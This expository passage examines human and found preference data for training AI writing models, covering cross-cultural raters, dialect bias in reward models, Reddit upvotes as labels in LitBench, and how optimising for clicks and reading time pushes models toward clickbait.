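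The evidence shows that models overuse a recognisable set of words, and that the overuse grows sharply in the stages of training after the base model. Human preferences probably contribute. The idea that these preferences come from raters in Africa remains a conjecture.

Researchers could test whether language and culture shape this preference by showing the same pairs to raters in several countries, with the same pay and reading time. They would need about 6,800 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that prefers the overused words 52.4% of the time from one that is indifferent, and more if each person rates many pairs. At a minute per pair of abstracts and $15 an hour, each group would cost $1,700. With pairs of 2,000-word stories and raters paid $25 an hour, each would cost about $57,000, which helps explain why the experiments used abstracts.

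### English and Chinese readers of long text

Preferences for particular words are easy to count, but readers from different literary traditions may also disagree about pace, sentiment or how a story should end. WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark by Ying and colleagues, comes closer to addressing these disagreements because its texts are long. First released in 2025 and revised in January 2026, it contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of stories, essays, poems, scripts and practical documents, all written by language models. An English pair averages about 2,290 words in total, which takes nearly ten minutes to read.

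Four people judged the English texts and seven the Chinese ones, after eight hours of training that included 50 practice examples. The Chinese group were native speakers of Mandarin, while the English group had "native or near-native fluency", which doesn't specify the variety of English they spoke. Both groups scored each text from 0 to 3, where 1 meant it resembled a middle-school essay and 3 meant it was fit for publication. If the English raters shared the work equally, with three raters per pair, each judged three-quarters of the English pairs, so one person's quirks could affect most of the English results.

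The benchmark included a pair only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. Three raters who each choose one of two texts will always split at least two to one, so the agreement rule excludes only pairs on which some raters gave both texts the same score.

Ying and colleagues used the pairs to test reward models, mainly to see whether they recognise good writing when neither text contains obvious errors. Each score below is the percentage of pairs on which the model agreed with the raters.

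| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (generative) | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (generative) | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The four conventional reward models, which output a bare score, average 52.7% across English and Chinese. The researchers contrast this with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure is one model's score in English. The three generative models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese, and the weakest of them did no better than chance in Chinese. The description of conventional models as indistinguishable from chance also doesn't fit RM-Mistral-7B, whose 62.6% in English, on 1,200 pairs, is more than eight standard errors above 50%.

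Some of the results need checking. In English, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same average, the same spread and identical scores in seven of the eight genres. Two unrelated models, one of them designed for mathematics, are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the category had only 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category. One model's score of 18.2% would then be two correct answers out of 11.

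The benchmark doesn't fully remove length as a cue either. Its designers describe the texts as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. In Chinese the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. The English medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words, so a minority of very long preferred texts accounts for much of the gap.

The results also cannot isolate the effect of culture, because the prompts, texts and raters all change with the language. The designers kept references to any one English-speaking country out of the English prompts and adapted the Chinese prompts to Mandarin rhetorical conventions. The list of genres includes wuxia and xianxia, Chinese traditions of martial-arts and immortal-hero fantasy. Preferred texts averaged 2.91 in English and 2.56 in Chinese, but the Chinese raters may have been stricter, the models may have written worse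 Chinese, or the Chinese prompts may have been harder. A bilingual team compared scoring standards on a sample of pairs, but the two groups still read different stories.

A cleaner design would give both language groups good translations of the same stories. Translation changes style, so a bilingual group would have to read both versions to show how much of the difference in preferences came from the translation. Two groups who read the same language, such as Nigerian and British readers of English, would be easier to compare.

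### Different readers, shared texts

Several projects have collected judgements from many countries, mostly on short texts. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score the replies. Model rankings varied between regions. But participants chose their own topics, so a difference between two countries could come from the topics as well as from the participants' tastes.

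In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among the same candidate replies. The participants' preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models did. The researchers then built Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The comparisons are between chatbot replies to everyday questions, so a preference for a warmer or more traditional answer may not carry over to a novel.

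Reward models can also penalize a variety of English that readers don't object to. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues tested reward models on texts in African American English and on matching texts in mainstream American English. African American English has its own grammar, in which "She be working" means that she works regularly. The reward models often scored the African American English version lower, and they predicted human preferences about four percentage points less accurately on those texts. A writing model trained against such scores would tend to change characters' speech towards mainstream English, so the characters in a novel set in Black Baltimore might no longer sound like people who live there. This is a prediction, since the study didn't test long fiction.

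Rewarding African American English wherever the user writes it is too simple a remedy, because preferences vary with the situation. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which English they wanted from a language model in seven situations. Participants tended to prefer mainstream English for formal uses such as email. They were more open to African American English in casual settings, but many wanted to switch it on themselves. They found automatic detection of the user's dialect more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. Many had reason to be wary, as employers and schools have long discriminated against people for how they speak and write.

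Another 228 Black Americans judged how authentic the models' African American English was. When the models had clear instructions and examples, participants rated it about as highly as transcripts of real speech. The samples were short continuations of interviews and social media posts, which are easier to write convincingly than a 300-page story with five distinct characters. Participants also weren't asked whether a story needed dialect at all.

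Readers with local knowledge also catch mistakes that others would miss. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), 108 people from 71 regions of India marked cultural misrepresentations in 540 stories written by six language models in English and Indian languages. They found at least one in 88% of the stories, and about five per story on average. In an earlier round, one participant noticed that a story served khakhra, a crisp Gujarati snack usually bought ready to eat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. A rater in London would probably have taken this for a nice domestic detail and might even have preferred the story because of it.

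The 88% doesn't measure how many of the stories Indian readers would reject. The annotators were looking for faults, and the categories include logical and grammatical errors that an outsider could also have found. Nobody applied the same test to human-written stories. The annotators also didn't compare texts, so the study doesn't show how much a cultural mistake would count against a good plot.

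Missing knowledge explains only some of the mistakes in the stories. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the mistakes into quiz questions, the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they often had the relevant fact but didn't use it in the story. Preference labels from local readers could help, since a reward model could learn from them to penalise such mistakes.

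There is good evidence that groups differ in which chatbot replies they prefer, but the size and even the direction of such differences are largely unmeasured for long fiction. Only WritingPreferenceBench and the Indian study clearly use stories or other extended writing, and neither has readers from different cultures compare the same texts.

### What wider recruitment corrects

Hiring raters from more places corrects a sampling error. If a model has readers on every continent but its raters come from two countries, those raters' habits count for too much. New raters also bring knowledge that the original raters lacked, such as how people eat khakhra.

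It does less for differences of taste, because the reward model still averages them. Suppose that 80% of readers in country A prefer spare prose, while 70% of readers in country B prefer ornate prose. A developer who hires 90% of its raters in B will find that 35% of labels favour the spare version. Hiring equally in both countries raises this to 55%. If the two styles start out equally likely, training at β = 0.1 gives these results:

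| Raters | Stories in spare prose | Stories that suit readers in A | Stories that suit readers in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% from B | 0.2% | 20% | 70% |
| Half from each country | 88% | 73% | 35% |
| Separate reward models for A and B | Nearly all in A, almost none in B | 80% | 70% |

If the countries have equally many readers, balanced hiring of raters raises the overall share of stories that suit their readers from 45% to 54%. But it makes things much worse for readers in B, because it changes which style dominates, and only 12% of stories are then in the other style.

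A single reward model can still learn different standards for different prompts, since its score depends on the prompt as well as the story. If Mandarin speakers judge the stories written for Chinese prompts, the model can apply their preferences to Chinese stories and different preferences to English ones. Averaging does the most damage within a language, because readers in Lagos and Leeds may type the same English request, which gives the model no basis for scoring a story differently for each of them.

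Asking readers what they want is safer than guessing from their spelling, dialect or location. Sandoval and colleagues' survey suggests that people who use a dialect with friends may not want it from a machine, and may resent a developer guessing without telling them. Nationality is also a crude guide to taste in fiction. In the example, a fifth of readers in A and nearly a third of those in B disagree with their own country's majority.

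Recruiting a wider range of raters also achieves little if the model writes every candidate in the same style. Someone who would love a digressive, proverb-filled story can then only pick the less disappointing of two similar ones. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary chatbot replies were too alike to reveal how people's values differed, so they generated contrasting candidates. For fiction, a developer could ask for versions that differ in pace, narrator or register, or include stories by human writers from the raters' own traditions.

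At the story prices worked out earlier, 2,000 labels cost about $49,000. Collecting that many separately for each of ten communities would cost nearly half a million dollars and give each one little more than a minimal reward model. Pay may be lower in some countries, but readers working in a second language take longer over each page. A shared model with a correction for each community would need fewer labels.

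## Upvotes and readership counts used as free labels

Paid labels are expensive, but story sites hold millions of judgements that readers made without pay. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, one member posts an idea for a story, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The forum had 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories when Fein and colleagues built LitBench from it in 2025.

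Forum readers also aren't paid, so they have no financial reason to skim. They choose their own stories and can abandon a dull one, as people do with books. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) call records of such choices "found" judgements, to distinguish them from judgements that researchers ask for. They collected 317 million found judgements on 2.8 million texts, including stories, jokes and news articles.

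When researchers use upvotes as preference labels, they compare two stories' totals after readers have voted. Someone who upvoted one story may never have opened the other, and the totals depend on things other than the stories themselves.

### What a vote mixes with quality

A story's expected total is roughly

upvotes = readers who see the story × share of them who upvote it

Suppose 4,000 people see a story posted an hour after its prompt, and 2% upvote it, giving it 80 votes. A second story is posted ten hours later, when interest has faded. Only 500 people see it, but 6% upvote it, giving it 30 votes. The first story gets more than twice as many votes, although readers of the second were three times as likely to upvote it.

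Early votes can widen such a gap. If a site lists popular stories first, a few early votes bring a story more readers, who add more votes. Spangher and colleagues cite experiments in which the same works did better or worse depending on what people saw of others' choices. *Reading Position Is the Baseline to Beat* (2026) describes a similar problem with predicting which sentences readers will highlight. Readers can see earlier highlights and may copy them. A difference in where people read can also look like a difference in what they prefer.

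Reputation can affect upvotes because an author with a following starts with readers who already like her work. Fein and colleagues list it as a possible influence, along with social dynamics, humour and the time of posting. The first version of their paper also cites a 2016 thesis that found altruism among people's motives for upvoting, so some votes may be meant to encourage a beginner.

Upvotes also correlate with length. *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) built an earlier dataset from the same forum by pairing stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories that had no upvotes or a negative score. In the training set, the popular stories averaged 491 words and the unpopular ones 453. Readers may like longer stories because they are better developed, or people who write more may also take more care with other aspects of their stories.

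The wide gap in votes makes the StoryER labels look more reliable than they are. A score of zero can mean that people disliked a story or that hardly anyone opened it. Chen and colleagues left out the newest stories, which had few votes whatever their quality, but didn't control for which of two stories in a pair came first. Their model picked the more popular story in 73.9% of test pairs, and some of that accuracy may come from predicting how many people saw each story.

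### How LitBench filters the votes

LitBench's procedure tries to remove some of these influences before training:

1. Put stories from before 2023 in the training set and later ones in the test set. No story can then appear in both, and the language models under test are less likely to have seen the test stories.
2. Drop stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, because a few stray votes can decide a small total.
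3. Drop stories under 50 words, which are often too short to count as fiction, and those over 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The stories that remain average about 550 words.
4. Pair stories written for the same prompt, so that a popular prompt gives neither story an advantage.
5. Keep a pair only if the gap is at least 25% of the winner's total, which removes near ties.
6. Keep a pair only if the winner appeared later, which removes wins that could come from a head start.
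7. Sort the remaining pairs by difference in length into 100 groups, and discard pairs until longer and shorter stories win equally often. Before this step, 65.25% of the winners were longer.

Chance could still decide many of the pairs that meet the vote thresholds. The smallest winning total is 14 votes, against 10 for the loser. If two equally good and equally visible stories shared 24 independent votes, they would split at least that widely 54% of the time. With ten times as many votes, a split of 140 to 100 or wider would occur only about 1% of the time. Many of LitBench's losing stories have close to 10 votes, so their labels are reliable only if the winners are well ahead.

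The timing rule discards doubtful pairs without correcting them. It would drop the example with 80 and 30 votes because the story with more votes was posted first. It also drops pairs in which the earlier story was better. The pairs it keeps can still be wrong, since a later story can get more votes than a better one because its author is well known or because it happened to get a run of votes soon after posting.

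Balancing the lengths means discarding at least 30% of the pairs, all of them surplus wins by longer stories. This reduces the accuracy of a model that always chooses the longer story from 65% to 50%. Discarding pairs costs little here because the votes already provide the labels. However, if longer stories really were better on average, the balanced pairs would no longer show it.

### How well models predict the votes

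Fein and colleagues had 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. A reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama picked the winner in 78% of the test pairs. A generative reward model that gave only a one-letter verdict did about as well, but one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict reached only 72%. The best of ten model judges was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 73%. It dates from early 2025, so newer judges may now match the best reward models.

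Fein and colleagues tested the filters by training a smaller, 1-billion-parameter Llama on less carefully chosen pairs. Without the timing rule, they had 395,000 pairs, nine times as many as in LitBench, but accuracy levelled off at 65%. With the timing rule but no balancing of lengths, they had 1.03 million pairs and accuracy reached 70%, but the model strongly preferred longer stories. The paper's first version and the version published in 2026 give the same figures.

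These results show that careful selection can help more than a much larger dataset, but each filter contributes less than they suggest. The test pairs went through the same filters as LitBench's training pairs, which favours a model trained on LitBench. The set of 1.03 million pairs also seems to include stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, so length was not the only difference. The model that reached 78% was also eight times the size, so the filters don't account for the whole rise from 70%.

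Even in filtered data, a model can predict votes from cues that have little to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues in another collection of r/WritingPrompts stories. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one (0.5 is chance). Their full model had an AUC of 0.79. As they removed the influence of up to 70 features they judged irrelevant to quality, its AUC fell by 0.05 and was approaching 0.73, so roughly a fifth of the model's advantage over chance came from these features.

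To control for confounders, Spangher and colleagues deleted signatures and web links from texts across their datasets, compared stories of similar length, and adjusted the scores for other features. A reward model could, for example, use a link to an author's other work as a sign that she has a following. Some of their choices are debatable. If forum readers upvote horror because they enjoy it, adjusting for genre removes a real preference. The researchers acknowledge that such controls change what the model predicts.

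Researchers now use these votes well beyond story writing. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained generative reward models on a mixture of code, mathematics, safety, general assistance and writing data, and some of the writing data came from LitBench's training pairs. Whatever earns votes on the forum besides quality can therefore also influence a general-purpose reward model.

### From forum votes to asked readers

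American and British crowd workers who compared pairs of new AI stories chose the one the reward model scored higher 57% of the time, according to the first version of the LitBench paper, or 56.4% according to the published version. Each of the 40 pairs was judged by 10 to 13 workers, for a total of 400 to 520 choices, so 56.4% is about 2.5 to 3 standard errors above an even split. The true uncertainty is larger, because choices about the same pair are not independent and 40 pairs is a small sample.

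The reward model's 78% accuracy measures agreement with vote totals, while the 57% measures agreement with individual choices, so the 21-point gap does not by itself show that the model was less accurate with real readers. If 56.4% of readers favoured the model's choice in every pair, the majority among 11 workers would agree with the model on 67% of pairs, and the majority among thousands would agree on nearly all of them.

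The texts also differed, because the reward model had learned from stories by forum members, while language models wrote all the new ones. Stories by two language models are probably closer in quality than stories by two amateur writers, who differ a lot in skill. The StoryER model had a similar problem. Its scores correlated with human judgements at 0.58 on two sets of human stories, but at only 0.34 and 0.19 on two sets of machine-written ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 stories also tends to select ones that the reward model overrates, as in overoptimisation.

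The readers were also different. The crowd workers earned $12 an hour to read stories that someone else had chosen, so some may have skimmed, and some may not share the forum users' taste. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, matched 73% of the forum's verdicts but performed at chance on the AI stories, which was worse than the reward model.

Having crowd workers compare the forum stories would separate the effect of the readers from that of the texts, but Fein and colleagues didn't do this. At the prices used earlier, it would cost about $4,700 to have three raters read each of 500 test pairs. If the raters agreed with the votes much less than 78% of the time, the votes would be a doubtful guide to what other readers like, though some of the disagreement would come from counting raters individually.

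The published paper also reports a test of the reward model on five benchmarks that Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues released in 2025. The benchmarks consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts, and experts supplied many of the labels. The model scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth, which has only 301 pairs. Choosing between two drafts of one passage is a different task from choosing between two stories, but a developer who wants a model to revise its own prose would get little help from these votes.

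### What won, and with whom

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what the forum liked. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. In one, a tyrannical queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. For a prompt that asked for a twist in 50 words or fewer, the winner described a singer who draws back velvet curtains, performs and bows to applause, then opens the microphone and pours out shampoo. It beat a story in which Satan murders God in an asylum.

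Losing stories were often dry or confusing, and some had too many characters. Their grammar was generally no worse than that of the winning stories, so a reward model trained on these votes has to learn more than grammatical correctness.

Their statistical analysis partly supports these impressions. A simple model based on 32 automatically discovered features predicted 61.2% of the votes. Witty or darkly humorous dialogue, a character's inner thoughts and storytelling that draws attention to itself all counted in a story's favour. Sustained first-person narration counted against it more than any other listed feature. Comparing stories for a single prompt matters because, as Spangher and colleagues point out, horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more votes, which would make first-person narration look like an advantage in a comparison across prompts.

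Fein and colleagues take these features as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality and not just popularity. That is reasonable up to a point, but the named features leave much of the full reward model's 78% unexplained. Voters could also like twists because of the format. A twist satisfies readers quickly in a 550-word reply to a stranger's idea, but a novel that depended on one every few pages would soon become tiring.

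The caveat that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged appears only in the first version of the paper. Its sources are a 2016 blog post about Reddit's official app and a 2025 web page of user statistics. Both describe Reddit as a whole, and the people who vote on short stories there may differ.

Pooled votes can also be a poor guide to individual voters' preferences. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study of 115 voters on a site where people compare chatbot answers. The study fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each voter's choices, and the resulting chatbot rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the pooled ranking. A different scoring method gave 0.43, so the lower figure may partly reflect how few votes each person had cast. Neither figure concerns stories, but both suggest caution about using pooled votes to infer any one reader's taste.

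### Sales, reviews, prizes and followers

Other records of what people read have different distortions:

| Record | What it favours besides good writing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forum upvotes | Early posting, quick jokes, known authors | Readers who never saw the story |
| Sales | Publicity, price, a famous name | What buyers thought after reading |
| Ratings and reviews | Books that still attract attention | People who gave up and said nothing |
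| Prizes and editors' picks | The taste of a few judges | Differences among the losers |
| Followers of a serial | Regular instalments, popular genres | Whether the ending was any good |

People click on or buy a book before reading it, so neither action shows whether they liked it. Readership counts, such as the Douban figures in StoryAlign, also include people who hated the book. Ratings at least come from people who claim to have an opinion of the book, but many readers never leave a rating. Chen and colleagues found that comments on r/WritingPrompts were mostly positive, apparently because few people comment on a poor story.

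*MajinBook* (2025), a catalogue of digital books, warns that ratings on the book site Goodreads date only from 2006, so they reflect contemporary taste even for old books. Such popularity figures also have survivorship bias, since they favour books that have remained visible.

Prizes come from people whose job is to judge, but few stories win one. The 66,189 stories that Spangher and colleagues had collected so far from contests run by the publishing-services company Reedsy included 64 winners and 130 shortlisted stories. Fewer than 0.3% of the stories have a positive label, and the rest could range from very poor to nearly chosen. Across the fields they studied, written criteria accounted for a larger share of what models could predict about experts' picks than about community votes.

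Commercial success may depend too much on factors outside the text to serve as a label. Spangher and colleagues studied stories from Royal Road, a site for serial fiction. They compared 637 that had moved to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited subscription service with 637 that had not, and none of their models could tell the two groups apart better than chance. Whether a story moves may depend more on the author's wish to earn money from it than on how well it is written.

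Royal Road's follower counts are more promising for long fiction. A follower has usually read some of the serial and wants the next chapter. But older serials have had more time to gather followers, and some genres have larger audiences, so Spangher and colleagues compared serials only within the same genre and year. The labels still favour stories that make readers want the next chapter, and a reader can follow a serial for hundreds of chapters before finding out that the author hasn't worked out an ending.

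## How training for clicks and attention rewards clickbait

A forum member who upvotes a story has at least had the chance to read it. Someone who clicks on a title has seen only the title, and perhaps a picture and a line or two of text. Her click shows that the title appealed to her, but not whether the text delivers what the title led her to expect, because she hasn't read it yet.

Clicks are tempting as training data because a busy website records huge numbers of them at almost no cost. Like views and reading time, they are an engagement signal, meaning a record of reader behaviour that a developer uses instead of asking readers for their judgement. A writing model that learns from such signals can learn to produce clickbait, which is text that attracts attention by promising or withholding something that the rest of the text doesn't deliver.

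### What clicks and reading time reward

Suppose a website publishes an article about sleep under two titles and shows each title 1,000 times. The plain title states the article's main finding. It gets 20 clicks, and 12 of those readers finish the article. The teasing title promises a secret that doctors overlook, which the article doesn't contain. It gets 30 clicks, but on average only 7.5 of those readers finish.

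A developer who rewards clicks will prefer the teasing title by 30 to 20, while one who rewards finished readings will prefer the plain title by 12 to 7.5. Collecting more clicks doesn't resolve the conflict, because it makes the teasing title more likely to come out ahead. That title would lead in clicks about 91% of the time after 1,000 views of each title, and almost always after 10,000.

The developer could add the two signals, counting each finished reading as w clicks. The plain title then scores higher when 20 + 12w exceeds 30 + 7.5w, that is, when w is above about 2.2. The click data don't determine w, so somebody has to decide how much a satisfied reader is worth.

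A writing model can increase reading time by padding, although reading time looks like a natural compromise. Suppose the article takes four minutes to read, and people who give up stop after 30 seconds. The model then stretches the teasing version to eight minutes and puts off the promised secret until the end, so people take longer to discover that there isn't one. Only five now finish, and the other 25 give up after a minute.

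| Per 1,000 views | Plain title | Teasing title | Teasing title, padded article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Finished readings | 12 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Minutes of reading | 52 | 41 | 65 |

The padded article has the fewest finished readings and the most reading time. Finished readings are the best of the measures in this example, but they favour short texts. Readers usually finish a 300-word sketch more often than a 3,000-word story, even if the story is better.

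Serials create an incentive to write cliffhangers, because the obvious training signal is whether a reader opens the next chapter. Suppose 90% of readers continue after a chapter that settles its main question, and 95% continue after one that breaks off mid-scene. After 20 such chapters, 12% of the original readers remain in the first case and 36% in the second. The five-point difference per chapter triples the remaining audience, so training on this signal would strongly favour chapters that break off.

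A cliffhanger is clickbait only if the author doesn't resolve it well. But the reward arrives when the reader opens the next chapter, long before she can tell whether the resolution was worth waiting for. The reward also contains no direct information about the ending, because no chapter follows the last one.

### How training exaggerates a winning headline

A developer can train a reward model on clicks by taking two titles for the same text and marking the one with more clicks as preferred. A reward model that sees only the titles can learn only which promises attract people. Winning titles might contain a strong adjective or leave their subject unnamed. Training then amplifies the majority's choice, as it does with any preference label. If teasing titles win 75% of tests against plain ones, and the two kinds start out equally likely, training at β = 0.2 makes teasing titles 243 times as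 likely.

Much of the research on this uses headline tests by Upworthy, a US news site that drew most of its audience from social media. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) counts 150,817 versions in 32,487 tests. These tests avoid several of the problems with upvotes, because no headline gets a head start and all the headlines in a test lead to the same article.

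Single tests are still noisy. One of Sudhir's examples compares two headlines about the death penalty. One gave the cost of an execution and got 19 clicks from 3,017 views. The other mentioned the execution of innocent people, hinted at something worse, and got 26 clicks from 2,974 views. Sudhir attributes the 38% higher click rate to the framing. But two equally attractive headlines would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so this test alone is weak evidence that the framing mattered.

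Thousands of tests together contain a clear pattern, and training exaggerates it. When Sudhir, a marketing professor at Yale, trained a model on the results with ordinary DPO, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model also overused a few words and almost stopped using rarer ones. *From What Works to Why It Works*, an undated abstract that appears to describe the same project, reports that the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%.

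A modest reader preference for "shocking" could have caused this jump, which multiplies the odds of a headline containing the word by about 110. If training reached the best possible solution at β = 0.1, headlines with the word would have needed to win only 62% of tests against otherwise equal headlines. The word may also have appealed to readers partly because it was rare. They would probably stop noticing it if it appeared in nearly half of all headlines, but a reward model fitted to old tests would keep scoring it highly.

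A similar problem appeared in an older experiment that aimed to write sensational headlines. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a scorer to distinguish online headlines that had attracted many comments from headlines written by a summarisation model. Maximising this score as a reward produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. Balancing the reward against ordinary training on examples worked better, and human judges called 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational. Since the examples it learned to score low were all machine-written, the scorer may partly have learned to recognise machine writing.

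### Separating a headline's appeal from its article's

A headline can get clicks that it did nothing to earn. If every headline for a celebrity scandal gets a click rate of about 3%, and every headline for a report on drainage gets about 1%, the difference comes from the articles. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, separate the two influences with the formula

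click rate = σ(article's appeal + headline's appeal)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. They estimate one appeal value for each article, so that a headline gets credit only for doing better or worse than other headlines for the same article.

Jung and An fitted this formula to Upworthy's views and clicks by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. On 2,892 later pairs of headlines, it picked the one with the higher click rate 87.4% of the time. A model trained on each headline's share of the clicks within its own test reached 86.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Training on shares also removes the article's appeal, because it compares only headlines for the same article, so the similar results don't mean that developers can ignore that appeal. Jung and An tried to test this more directly by using a single appeal value for all articles,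 but that training run failed to converge.

The models would be somewhat less accurate on typical pairs, because each test pair was the one in its experiment with the most clearly different click rates. On the same pairs, the Qwen model without training on clicks was right only 53.7% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. Clicks therefore contain information that neither model could supply when asked.

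Some of that information contradicts common ideas about clickbait. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one, although the untrained Qwen model preferred those with a question mark. In one test, the losing headline named Batman and ended with a question, and 0.27% of viewers clicked it. The winning headline mentioned only that a superhero had a mental illness, and 1.20% clicked it. A model trained on this pair might learn to avoid question marks, but it might also learn to leave out the name readers want to know.

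Jung and An had much less success predicting attention after the click. Using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, they trained the Qwen model to choose which of two videos a user had watched for more than about 18 seconds or to the end. Given only the captions, it was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A caption leaves out most of what is in a video, just as a title leaves out most of an article, so a reward model that sees only titles could also predict clicks well and reading time poorly. Jung and An suggest that their click predictor could serve as a reward model, but they haven't tried it.

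### Tests with real audiences

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing model trained for clicks that advertisers used. When an advertiser enters some text, the model suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore.

The researchers at Meta took their training data from earlier tests in which advertisers had written several texts for one ad. Because the image, title and target audience stayed the same, a difference in click rates came from the text or from chance. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each. This gave them about 7 million pairs, which they used to train a reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

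The reward model chose the more-clicked text in only about 57% of new pairs. Noise in the labels could explain much of this low accuracy. If two texts have true click rates of 3% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views, the text with the higher rate would get more clicks only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with the label.

Jiang and colleagues then trained AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, against this reward model. Besides the usual drift penalty, they subtracted a penalty for length, because the model otherwise tended to write overly long texts. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after the text had become repetitive or irrelevant, which the researchers attribute to overoptimisation. To choose a stopping point, they monitored training with another reward model fitted to different data and, despite having 7 million click-based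 labels, still asked people to compare a small number of texts.

A ten-week test of AdLlama in early 2024 included 34,849 US advertisers, who each received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, at about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers in the AdLlama group also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked its text better and that the extra clicks didn't come from text they were embarrassed to use.

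It is less clear what people did after clicking. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used clicks in place of purchases, which were too rare to provide a good training signal. An ad that promised a bigger discount than the shop offered would get clicks and disappoint people. A click on an ad also reflects more of the writing than a click on an article does, because people can read the ad text before they click. They have yet to see only the shop's website, which the model didn't write.

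A project at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, shows how restrictions on the writing model can help. Nextdoor sends emails about local posts and had used the first few words of each post as the subject line. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, compared these with subject lines written by ChatGPT. In one case, the original line broke off after "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", while ChatGPT's was a complete sentence about supporting backyard chickens. ChatGPT's line got only 56% as many clicks per email. The researchers thought it sounded like marketing. It also told people what the petition was about, while the unfinished line gave them a reason to open the email. A reward model trained on such cases could learn to give informative subject lines lower scores.

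Subject lines that ChatGPT wrote from scratch reduced visits to Nextdoor by 6.5%. When the researchers told it to extract the most interesting part of the post instead, visits fell by 2.8%. They then trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons and used it to choose between ChatGPT's extract and the post's opening words. This raised visits by 1%, even though the reward model picked the right line only 66.85% of the time. Both candidates came from the post, so they were unlikely to mislead readers about what it contained. This may also be part of why the gain was small.

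Later systems generate more varied headlines and choose among them for each user. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) tested such a system on a news and information feed with about 100 million daily users. Clicks per view rose by 2.57% and dwell time (the time users spent) by 0.87%. The paper takes the increase in dwell time as a sign that the headlines were not just clickbait.

That conclusion depends on how the platform measured dwell time. If the figure is the average time per opened article, people read slightly longer and the conclusion is reasonable. If it is total time, people read for about 1.7% less time per click than before, assuming the number of views stayed the same. Honest headlines could also lead to a small drop, since a better headline attracts some people with only a mild interest in the subject. A survey of readers who had opened the articles would have been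 more informative than either figure.

### Penalising clickbait

The obvious way to correct a reward that favors clickbait is to subtract a penalty for it. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, applying the penalty while a language model is writing, without changing the model itself. They argue that clickbait differs from legitimate appeal only in degree. A headline may hold back some detail, for instance, but it becomes clickbait when it withholds the main fact.

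Their system scores each possible next word as

log-probability under the language model + a × appeal − b × clickbait

Two small models score the headline so far for appeal and clickbait, and the editor sets a and b. To train these models, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini exaggerate neutral Reuters headlines with tactics such as emotional triggers. The clickbait scorer distinguished the originals from the exaggerated versions almost perfectly, but the researchers recognise that this was an easy test because the training and test examples were made the same way.

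The published rewrites are less convincing. One neutral headline was about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the clickbait penalty, the system rewrote it as a question about what was behind the investment. With the penalty, it described the deal as lucrative and added the question "at what cost to taxpayers". This second version insinuates more than the first and leaves out the sum. Aperstein and colleagues present such examples as more restrained and faithful, but they didn't measure clicks or ask readers to judge the headlines.

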